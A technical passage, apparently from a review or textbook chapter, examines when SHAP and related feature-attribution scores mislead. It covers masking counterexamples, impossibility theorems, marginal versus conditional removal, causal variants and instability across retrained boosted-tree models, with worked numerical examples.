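Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that such cases exist for Boolean functions with arbitrarily many features. One construction that gives a relevant feature a score of zero starts with any non-constant function of m features, then adds a copy that takes m new features and a switch that selects one of the two copies. The input is chosen so that both copies receive the same values and output 1. When a set A of the unselected copy's features and a set B of the selected copy's features are already fixed to their input values, fixing the switch changes the average output by half the difference between the selected copy's average given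 B and the unselected copy's average given A. Swapping A and B between the copies gives a change with the same size and weight but the opposite sign, so the changes cancel and the switch scores exactly zero.

In other constructions from the same paper, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score, both mismatches occur in one explanation, or an irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

A defender of SHAP could point out that the zero at (1, 1, 1) is not absurd. Flipping the switch alone leaves the output at 1, because x₂ and x₃ agree. That defence fails for a regression tree in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The tree outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −½ if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), with a uniform background, the scores are

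- φ₁ = ½(1 − ¾) + ½(1 − 5/4) = ⅛ − ⅛ = 0
- φ₂ = ½(5/4 − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

In a model with four possible inputs, changing x₁ would move the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing x₂ would have no effect. SHAP nevertheless assigns zero to x₁ and attributes the entire difference from the average output to x₂, which is the strong form of masking.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article from the same group, gives a similar example, in which a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts one for every honours student, four or seven for other arts students, depending on where they come from, and none for everyone else. The explanation for an urban honours student in the sciences gives honours status a score of 0, urban background 0.08 and field of study −0.5. If the four and seven are changed to two and three, honours status gets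 the largest score, 0.28, although the model still predicts one for every honours student.

### How common the mismatches are

Huang and Marques-Silva checked every Boolean function of four features, 65,536 in all. In 99.7 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value for at least one input. In 62 per cent, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and in 12 per cent, a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero.

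These figures overstate how often the problem occurs, because they count a function if the problem occurs at even one of its 16 inputs. Across all functions and inputs, relevant features received a score of zero 43,008 times in 1,048,576 predictions, so the strong mismatch affects at most about 4 per cent of predictions. Most of the functions are also very unlike trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva found no relevant feature with a score of exactly zero in classifiers built from decision trees trained on six public datasets.

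In the trained classifiers, irrelevant features outranked relevant ones for 3 per cent of inputs on one dataset and for more than half on three others. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports more such rankings in publicly available decision trees and decision diagrams.

### Relevance and average contribution

One can reply that relevance and average contribution are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) rules out the Shapley value as a way to turn minimal sufficient sets into scores, because computing it requires other sets too.

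The reply works well for irrelevant features with nonzero scores. SHAP guarantees a score of zero only if adding the feature to S never changes v(S), whatever features S already contains. At (1, 0, 1), x₃ fails this condition because knowing only that x₃ = 1 raises the average output from ½ to ¾. Its score of ⅛ correctly reflects its effect across the whole range of inputs. Whether that effect belongs in an explanation of this prediction depends on what the user wants to know.

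For relevant features that score zero, the reply makes much the same concession as the fair-division defence, that the arithmetic is right but a zero does not mean the feature played no part. Raskutti and colleagues agree, and add that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function.

The switch function shows how much the value function matters. Suppose the features are independent and x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1 in fractions r, p and q of the background. The score of the switch at (1, 1, 1) then works out as

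φ₁ = ½(1 − r)(p − q)

The switch's score is exactly zero only if x₂ and x₃ are equally common (or the switch is always on). With r = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the score is 0.1. Exact zeros of this kind are therefore fragile, and counts based on a uniform background are a poor guide to how often they occur with real data. Scores close to zero are less fragile, because they only need p and q to be similar. A fixed baseline does not remove the problem, since the switch also scores zero with the baseline (0, 0, 0).

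### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues trace the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula. Their corrected SHAP scores keep the formula but replace the average output with a value function v(S) that is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For a numerical output, the user can set a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same.

The change prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so adding a feature can raise v but never lower it. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines voting games by this same property, but the value functions used for explanation need not have it. Since no contribution is negative, a feature scores zero only if adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient, which is true exactly when the feature is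 irrelevant.

For the switch function, the corrected scores are ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙ at (1, 1, 1), and ½, ½ and 0 at (1, 0, 1), which removes both mismatches. In the regression tree, x₁ has a score of 1 and x₂ has a score of 0.

The corrected scores still have the weak form of masking, and in one respect they make it worse. At (1, 1), the only minimal sufficient set for AND and for XOR contains both features, while for OR either feature is sufficient alone. The corrected scores are ½ and ½ for all three rules, whereas ordinary SHAP with a uniform background gives each rule different scores.

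The corrected scores are also harder to compute. *The Explanation Game* (2025) notes that they can be applied to any model for which it is possible to decide whether a set of fixed features is sufficient. But sufficiency is a claim about every possible input, and someone who can only query a black box can rarely check them all. Létoffé and colleagues also consider explanations based on a sample of the model's behaviour, but these guarantee sufficiency only within the sample.

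Huang and Marques-Silva point to a family of Boolean circuits for which exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm, even with full access to these circuits, can always compute a score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features.

### Two models, one attribution

The counterexamples so far concern particular inputs to particular functions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that holds at any input, about what a user can infer from an attribution. The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. In algorithmic recourse, the user might ask whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some feature to improve the chance of approval. In a search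 for spurious features, the user might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the background.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

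SHAP with marginal sampling has both properties, and so does integrated gradients. LIME does not, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the background includes at least one value more than δ away. One training example may be enough to provide it. The second assumption is that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in any chosen way within δ of the current value and continue piecewise linearly beyond it. Moderately sized ReLU neural networks meet this condition.

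Now let the user choose between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", by any rule that looks only at the attribution for x. Specificity is the rule's success rate when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is its success rate when the second is true, each taken over the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

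A coin toss achieves ½ for both and already reaches this limit. No way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better.

A model with one feature shows the idea of the proof. Let the input be 0, let δ be 1, and let the background be the single point 3. Completeness then fixes the score at f(0) − f(3). Between −1 and 1, let model A be f(t) = t, which rises, and model B be f(t) = −t, which falls. Beyond t = 1, let A continue with slope −1.5 and B with slope −0.5, so that both reach −2 at t = 3. Both models output 0 at the input, so both get a score of 2. Any rule that uses only this score to decide whether a model rises or falls near the input must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

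With other slopes, both models could score 0 or any other number instead of 2. If the background is spread out, adjusting the slope gives the required average. If there are more features, one can add a separate function for each without changing the first feature's score, because of linearity.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published analysis of cancer trials (Liu and others, 2021), which inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values alone are not enough to establish it.

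The theorem depends on curvature, not on one feature masking another. Models A and B have only one feature, and the version with more features contains no interactions. The proposed remedy, interaction scores, would therefore not distinguish these models, because every score would be zero. A plot of the output against the feature would distinguish them.

### Beyond the worst case

A guarantee over all possible models is a demanding standard, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examine how often the score and the slope have opposite signs within a simple family of models. The family is f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that, at x = 1 and under a condition on the background, the signs differ at least a quarter of the time. For example, if n = 2, and x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6 over the background, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1.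 The signs then differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30 per cent of draws.

Experiments also tested these methods on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, moving features by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test of recourse and spurious features. LIME and methods based on slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. These results suggest that the theorem applies beyond contrived cases, at least for questions about small changes, which a comparison with a distant background is poorly suited to answer.

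The result does not cover SHAP with conditional sampling, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result but give no proof. It also does not apply when the user knows that the model is simple, and for a linear model the usual methods recover the behaviour exactly. Finally, the result assumes that the user sees the attribution for only one input. In the example above, the score at any other point t would be f(t) + 2, so scores at several nearby points would show how f varies and distinguish A from B.

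A user who can compute those scores can also query the model directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this instead once the task is clearly defined. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, the user can change it at random many times within that range and check whether the output changes. This works if the model's slope is bounded. An output that changes noticeably must then differ from its starting value over a stretch of some minimum length, and the chance that every query misses that stretch shrinks quickly as the number of queries grows.

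The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten watermark pixels, each allowed to change by 5 per cent, an estimated 20,000 queries would detect a 1 per cent change in output more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Testing one feature at a time takes far fewer queries but, like occlusion, would miss the role of the switch at (1, 1, 1).

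## Correlated inputs and the choice of removal rule

Random changes to a model's inputs don't preserve the correlations between them. An explanation method can therefore query the model with a medical record that may never occur, such as one with a height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 40 kilograms. Whether SHAP does so depends on its removal rule, which can also determine whether a feature scores zero.

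### Samples that ignore correlation

Standard tabular LIME draws a new value for each feature separately, so the features in its samples are uncorrelated even when they are strongly correlated in the data. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* that a LIME weight describes what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. That is unrealistic if the features tend to change together.

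SHAP with marginal sampling (marginal SHAP) preserves the dependence among the absent features but breaks their dependence on the present features, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes.

Suppose two features each follow a standard normal distribution, their correlation is 0.9, and the input to explain is (1, 1). When x₁ is present and x₂ is absent, marginal SHAP draws x₂ from the whole dataset, so half of its queries to the model combine x₁ = 1 with a negative x₂. Only about 2 per cent of real cases with x₁ = 1 have a negative x₂.

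Conditional SHAP draws x₂ only from cases with x₁ = 1, which avoids the unrealistic inputs but lets credit flow between the two features.

### Two linear models

Learning that either of these two features equals 1 raises the expected value of the other from 0 to 0.9. The table shows the results of both rules at (1, 1) for the model f = x₁, which uses only the first feature, and the model f = x₁ − x₂.

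| Model and rule | v(0) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | φ₁, φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| x₁, conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| x₁ − x₂, marginal | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1, −1 |
| x₁ − x₂, conditional | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1, −0.1 |

For f = x₁, the two rules differ only in v(2). With x₂ = 1 known and x₁ absent, marginal SHAP expects an output of 0 and conditional SHAP expects 0.9. The conditional scores are then

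- φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55
- φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45

The model never reads x₂, but x₂ gets almost as much credit as x₁.

For f = x₁ − x₂, marginal SHAP computes v(1) as 1 − 0 and v(2) as 0 − 1. Conditional SHAP computes them as 1 − 0.9 and 0.9 − 1, because each feature brings the other's expected value with it:

- φ₁ = ½(0.1 − 0) + ½(0 + 0.1) = 0.1
- φ₂ = ½(−0.1 − 0) + ½(0 − 0.1) = −0.1

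The two features have strong, opposing effects, but their scores are close to zero. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0 while x₂ stays at 1 would still lower the output by 1. If the correlation is ρ, the scores are 1 − ρ and −(1 − ρ), so they approach zero as ρ approaches 1.

Unequal weights can produce an exact zero. For f = 11x₁ − 9x₂ at the same input, conditional SHAP uses v(1) = 11 − 8.1 = 2.9, v(2) = 9.9 − 9 = 0.9 and v(12) = 2, so

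φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(2 − 2.9) = 0

The other feature gets the whole output of 2. Yet setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output to 11, and marginal SHAP gives scores of 11 and −9. Correlation can therefore cause the strong form of masking in a model with no interaction or curvature.

### The case for marginal removal

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling but used marginal sampling as an approximation, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, tried to estimate the conditional values more accurately. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that SHAP should be defined with marginal sampling instead.

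The argument for marginal sampling separates a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into a model. A person's weight depends partly on height, but typing a different height into the model does not change the number in the weight field. Within the model, the inputs are the causes and the output is the effect. Marginal sampling measures the effect of one input by setting it and letting the others vary as they usually do. This requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world. Conditional sampling mixes the effect of an input with the effects of the inputs correlated with it.

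Marginal SHAP therefore gives zero to any feature that the model never uses, while conditional SHAP can give such a feature a nonzero attribution, as the 0.45 in the first example shows.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, including 1,000 runs with linear models fitted to smartphone sensor data, and found larger errors with conditional sampling. They measured error against each feature's weight times its distance from its average. For a linear model, that is the marginal SHAP value, so they assumed the definition in dispute. Aas and colleagues instead treated conditional values as the true ones and found Kernel SHAP inaccurate. Because each comparison assumes one of the definitions, neither can settle which to use.

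### The case for conditional removal

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to represent what someone would predict if they knew only the features in S. Of all such predictions, the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error. For example, someone who knows a patient's height would estimate the patient's weight from people of similar height rather than from the whole population.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) adds an objection to marginal sampling that does not depend on this definition. No training data constrains a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, so that behaviour is largely an accident of training, and marginal SHAP averages it into its scores.

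They tested this on artificial data with 20 features. In 99 per cent of cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. The remaining cases were outliers, in which the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest scores to those five features. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

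This happened because marginal sampling combined features from cases with different hidden values, which created new outliers. The test suits conditional SHAP unusually well, since the model's whole task was to detect broken correlations. But fraud detection and equipment monitoring involve similar tasks, so the result matters in practice.

In a second experiment, on hidden bias, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5 per cent of people. Averaged over the dataset, the new network's marginal SHAP value for sex was zero, while conditional SHAP values gave similar explanations for both networks.

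That zero is roughly right if an auditor wants to know whether the network responds to the sex field, but misleading if the auditor wants to know whether the predictions still carry information about sex through other features.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a case in which marginal SHAP is harder to defend. Some models rely entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones. An adversary can design that difference so that the marginal rule itself masks the sensitive feature, giving it no credit.

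According to Sarpong and Commey, that paper's remedy keeps marginal removal but restricts the replacement values to realistic combinations. This weakens the guarantee that unused features receive no credit. For f = x₁, restricting the draws of x₁ to values that plausibly occur with x₂ = 1 would raise their average above zero, so x₂ would again receive credit.

Conditional SHAP has a corresponding limitation in that it gives the same explanation to any two models that agree on realistic inputs. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ would get identical scores. An engineer could not use those scores to determine what would happen if the sensor for x₂ failed.

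Conditional removal is also much harder to compute. The survey of estimation methods by Chen and colleagues gives the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which few people in any dataset share exactly. One can accept similar heights, assume a normal distribution or train a second model to fill in the missing values, but each option can introduce errors that are hard to measure, because the true conditional averages are unknown for real data.

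The name "SHAP" does not always identify the removal rule. Kernel SHAP uses marginal sampling, while SHAP's software for tree models has offered both a marginal version and a "path-dependent" version that is meant to approximate conditional values. Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent version tracked the marginal scores instead, but gave extra credit to the features on which trees split first.

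### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that both rules are legitimate and suit different purposes. Marginal SHAP describes the function the model computes ("true to the model"), while conditional SHAP describes which features carry information about the output ("true to the data").

Their example of the first purpose is a loan applicant who wants to reduce a predicted risk of default. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values. They then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking can include features that the model does not use, and changing those does not lower the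 predicted risk.

This favours marginal SHAP almost by construction, since its score for a feature in a linear model is exactly the change in output from moving that feature to its average. It also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the others stay fixed, but paying off a debt may change several entries at once.

For the second purpose, the experiment used gene activity measurements from patients with leukaemia. It simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus noise. The model fitted to this data was a Lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped.

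Replacing Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights across correlated features, improved marginal SHAP. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP values took six hours. A scientist studying the data may therefore do better to change the model than the removal rule.

Crediting unused features can also be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey records from 25,535 people. Conditional SHAP gave substantial importance to body-mass index, which was not an input. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, an auditor could take such a score as a warning that other features were standing in for it, but could not tell from the score which ones.

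### Using causal order

Both rules treat correlated features symmetrically, but one feature may cause another. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes using causal knowledge to limit the orders in which features are added. If x₁ causes x₂, only orders that place x₁ before x₂ count, so x₂ gets credit only for what it adds once x₁ is known. The scores still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, but two features that play the same part in the value function no longer have to receive the same score.

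*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) changes the value function instead. Setting a feature to its value in x shifts the features that it causes but leaves its own causes alone. For the two linear models at (1, 1), the methods give:

| Method and assumption | f = x₁ | f = x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric, x₁ causes x₂ | 1, 0 | 0.1, −0.1 |
| Asymmetric, x₂ causes x₁ | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, −0.1 |
| Causal, x₁ causes x₂ | 1, 0 | 0.55, −0.55 |
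| Causal, x₂ causes x₁ | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, −0.55 |

The asymmetric rows use conditional sampling. Causal order can remove the credit for an unused feature, but only if that feature is the effect. If x₂ is the cause, it gets a credit of 0.9 even though the model doesn't use it, which makes sense only if the goal is to trace where the prediction originates. For f = x₁ − x₂, asymmetric values are no better than ordinary conditional ones, while causal values recover about half of each feature's effect.

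Medical genetics shows why researchers might still want such scores. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding gene data to a clinical model often improves its predictions less than hoped. One reason is that clinical variables, such as tumour stage, already carry much of the genes' effect. Removing the gene data then changes the predictions little, which can make the genes look irrelevant to the disease.

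One study applied asymmetric Shapley values to records from 845 patients with colorectal cancer, of whom 253 had a relapse or other recorded event. If the three features are genes, disease stage and a confounder such as age, requiring genes to come before stage leaves three of the six orders. The genes then receive credit for effects that pass through disease stage. In a small simulation, imposing this order clearly increased the importance of the genetic variable.

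The method needs conditional sampling. With marginal sampling, a feature in a linear model contributes the same amount in every order, so restricting the orders would not change its attribution. The method also needs a defensible causal order. In the software package *shapr* (2025), the user supplies at least a partial order and, for causal values, must state which groups of features are subject to confounding. Chen and colleagues object in their survey that such knowledge is missing in the vast majority of applications.

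### Malware, particle jets and sea temperatures

Malware detectors often use strongly correlated features. A Windows program's byte counts, text strings and header fields all come from the same file, and compressing that file changes many of them together. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that if m features encode identical information and the model uses only one, conditional SHAP gives each of them 1/m of the credit. They also prove that an unused feature's score can change sign when the data change. In the earlier example with f = x₁, changing the correlation from 0.9 to −0.9 changes the score of x₂ at (1, 1) from 0.45 to −0.45, although the model and input stay the same.

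The main experiment added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018, a public malware dataset. With one copy each of 20 features, the total SHAP credit of the originals in a LightGBM tree model fell from 4.08 to 2.06, close to the predicted half. With up to 100 copies, the loss stayed between about 40 and 50 per cent. The losses for XGBoost, another tree model, were erratic. Some groups of features lost more than 80 per cent, and a few gained credit.

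These results support the 1/m rule less strongly than Mohseni and colleagues suggest. Under the rule, adding a hundred copies of a feature should have reduced the original's credit by about 99 per cent. They attribute the smaller drop to the trees splitting on only a few of the copies. But a truly fixed detector could not split on new features, so they appear to have retrained the trees. If so, the shift in credit reflects both the explanation method and a change in which features the model uses.

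*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) studies networks that classify jets (sprays of particles) by whether a quark or a gluon produced them. Gluon jets tend to be wider and to contain more particles. One network used the number of particles, the width of the jet and two other measurements. Marginal SHAP scored narrow jets as evidence for a gluon, the opposite of what physicists expect.

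Vent and colleagues blame the negative score for narrowness on marginal sampling, which varies the number of particles independently of the width. But by their own account, the network had learned that a narrow jet with many particles is typical of gluons, so the negative score may correctly describe its function. Similarly, the output of the model 11x₁ − 9x₂ tends to rise with x₂ in the data, because x₂ is positively correlated with x₁, even though the weight for x₂ is negative. Vent and colleagues computed no conditional SHAP values, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

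The remedy was to replace the width with a ratio that is less correlated with the number of particles. The scores then matched physical expectations, and accuracy, measured as the chance of ranking a random quark jet above a random gluon jet, rose from 0.863 to 0.872. The new input required a new network, so the remedy changed the model as well as the explanation.

Chen and colleagues suggest a similar remedy in general, because the marginal and conditional rules agree when inputs are independent. The drawback is that the scores then describe the new features. In the normal example, the sum and difference of the inputs are independent, so one could rewrite f = x₁ − x₂ in terms of them. At (1, 1) the difference equals its average of zero, so both new features score zero. These scores are correct, but they do not show that changing either original feature would change the output.

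Evidence from geoscience suggests that correlated inputs do not always make SHAP inaccurate. Researchers trained 360 neural networks on simulated maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, using nine levels of correlation and four training-set sizes. The networks had to learn a sum of known curves, one per cell, so each cell's true contribution was known. Stronger correlation did not reduce the average agreement between SHAP and the true contributions, but made it much more variable. Most of that variation disappeared with a million training examples.

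This is probably because the networks had learned different functions, which SHAP described fairly accurately. Adding the scores of neighbouring cells also gave almost the same result as scoring each block of cells as one feature. However, any model close to a sum of single-cell curves would be expected to give this result, whatever the correlation. The experiment provides little evidence about models with strong interactions, where unrealistic combinations of inputs could distort the scores more.

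### Whether a nonlinear explanation would help

Joint effects depend on the removal rule too, as the AND example showed. For two features, the joint effect is v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(0). Marginal removal gives a joint effect of zero for all three linear models in this section, as it should. With conditional removal at (1, 1), the separate and joint effects are:

| Model | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Joint effect |
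|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 11x₁ − 9x₂ | 2.9 | 0.9 | −1.8 |

The first row shows a large interaction in a model that uses only one feature. The −0.9 comes from overlapping information in the data, but a reader could easily mistake it for redundancy inside the model. In the second row, the joint term adds nothing, and the two opposing effects are still almost invisible.

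In the third row, the joint term shows that the SHAP value of zero for x₂ came from cancellation, because the separate effect of 0.9 and half of the joint effect add up to zero. But the separate effect is still positive, while the model's weight for x₂ is −9.

Fitting a nonlinear surrogate involves the same choice when selecting the samples. If the samples break the correlation, the surrogate has to match the black box on inputs that never occur, which may make it less accurate on realistic ones. If the samples preserve the correlation, x₂ alone accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in x₁, so a short surrogate can use the wrong feature and still fit well.

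## What a trained model does with correlated inputs

Training divides the weight between correlated features, perhaps arbitrarily. A removal rule then divides credit between those features in the trained model. A feature that is informative about the target can therefore score zero in an explanation that describes the model exactly.

Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data, and the target y equals x₁. Every model of the form

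f = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

then predicts y perfectly. The data give no reason to prefer a = 1 to a = 0, or even to a = 3, which gives the features weights of 3 and −2. The training method has to choose.

Ridge regression penalizes squared weights, and a² + (1 − a)² is smallest at a = ½, so it splits the weight evenly between the two features. Lasso penalizes absolute weights, which add up to 1 for every a from 0 to 1, so the split depends on details of the algorithm, which may keep one feature and drop the other.

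At the input (1, 1), if both features average zero, marginal SHAP gives them scores of a and 1 − a. Ignoring the slight shrinkage from the penalties, the scores are ½ and ½ for ridge, and 1 and 0 for a Lasso that kept x₁. Both explanations are accurate. (Conditional SHAP would give equal scores in either case.)

This model does not use x₂, so its attribution is zero, even though x₂ predicts y just as well as x₁ does. An engineer who wants to know whether a fault in x₂ would affect the model gets the right answer, but a medical researcher looking for signs of a disease could wrongly discard one. The explanation masks nothing under the definition of masking used so far, because the prediction does not depend on x₂. The masking happened during training, which gave x₁ weight that it could equally well have given x₂.

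### Early splits in boosted trees

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors (residuals) that the earlier trees left. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this process favours whichever correlated feature the model happens to use first.

When two features are correlated, a model can give one of them weight that belongs to the other. Let y = x₁ + x₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Fitting y with x₁ alone gives x₁ a weight of 1.9, because it also stands in for most of x₂. This fit accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in y, leaving only 5 per cent for x₂ to explain. If training stops there, x₂ has no weight, although it contributes as much to y as x₁ does.

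Real boosting takes much smaller steps, which in the linear example would undo the first feature's advantage. After a small step on x₁, the residual is more closely related to x₂ than to x₁, so the next step would use x₂. Caraker and colleagues hypothesize that with trees, the feature chosen first instead keeps a slight advantage that builds up. Their most direct evidence comes from a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, its importance scores became more concentrated on some of the five features. When they averaged independent models with the same total number of trees, the concentration stayed flat.

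The size of the effect is less clear. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) predicts that the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as a feature correlated with it, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratio was 1.99 for trees with one split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep. For trees ten levels deep, the measured ratio was 2.23 even at ρ = 0.3, so a large part of the imbalance in those trees has little to do with strong correlation.

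The same paper gives an infinite ratio for Lasso at any positive correlation, on the grounds that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each group. This claim is too strong, because for y = x₁ + x₂ with equal variances, a Lasso with a small penalty keeps both features and gives them equal weights.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) to make the scores less dependent on such choices. It trains 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen settings and restricts each tree to 10 to 50 per cent of the features, so different models tend to rely on different members of a correlated group. It keeps the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, selects up to 30 of these that differ in the features they use, and averages their marginal SHAP values.

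They tested it on artificial data with 50 features in ten groups of five. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between importance rankings from 50 repetitions, where 1 means the rankings are all identical.

| Method | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 | Prediction error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| One long sequence of about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |
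| Average over random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

Averaging across models prevented the loss of stability that single models showed at high correlation. Retraining with different random seeds worked as well here as DASH's selection of models. The long sequence was meant to isolate the effect of sequential training, but it was also the least stable method with uncorrelated features and the worst at prediction, so its low stability is weak evidence about correlated features in particular.

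The gain was much larger on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, whose 30 features include near-duplicates such as a tumour cell's radius, perimeter and area. DASH raised stability from 0.376 to 0.925, a final score 0.063 higher than that from averaging over seeds. All the repetitions used the same split of the data, so stability here measures agreement between training runs, not between samples of patients.

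DASH's rankings also scored well on accuracy, but accuracy was measured against an equal split of credit within each group. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is a choice. If a model uses only one feature of a correlated pair, an explanation that credits only that feature is legitimate.

### No ranking is faithful, stable and complete

Since retrained models can disagree about correlated features, one might look for a ranking that suits all of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that none exists under certain conditions. It calls a ranking

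- faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher importance;
- stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce;
- complete if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

The theorem assumes the "Rashomon property", which means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which j has higher importance than k and another in which the order is reversed.

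The proof begins with a complete ranking, which must place one of the two features higher, say j. If the ranking is stable, it places j above k for every model. But one of the models gives k the higher importance, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. The same argument applies if the ranking places k higher. In the example of the copied feature, the two models could have a = 0.8 and a = 0.2.

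Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The result is correct, but it follows almost directly from its assumption. If two models order a pair of features differently, no fixed order can match both, whether or not the features are correlated. Correlation matters because it makes such disagreements likely. When two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model produces an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged.

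Real features are rarely interchangeable, and a high correlation alone does not make two features change order when their attributions are compared between models. Among 50 boosted-tree models of the breast cancer data, two measures of cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98 and changed order in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" had a correlation of 0.82 but changed order in only 2 per cent. In data from LendingClub, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much as length of credit history.

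For the rankings to be unstable, training must also vary in some way. When every tree used all the rows and columns, 50 runs with different seeds produced identical rankings. Fixing the seed only hides the instability, because the rankings changed again when models with the same seed were trained on different 80 per cent samples of the data.

Kernel SHAP's sampling can also make explanations of neural networks disagree, but in an experiment by Caraker and colleagues, most of the instability came from differences between retrained networks. When they explained one network 20 times with different background samples, 11 per cent of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Across 20 retrained networks, the figure was 87 per cent.

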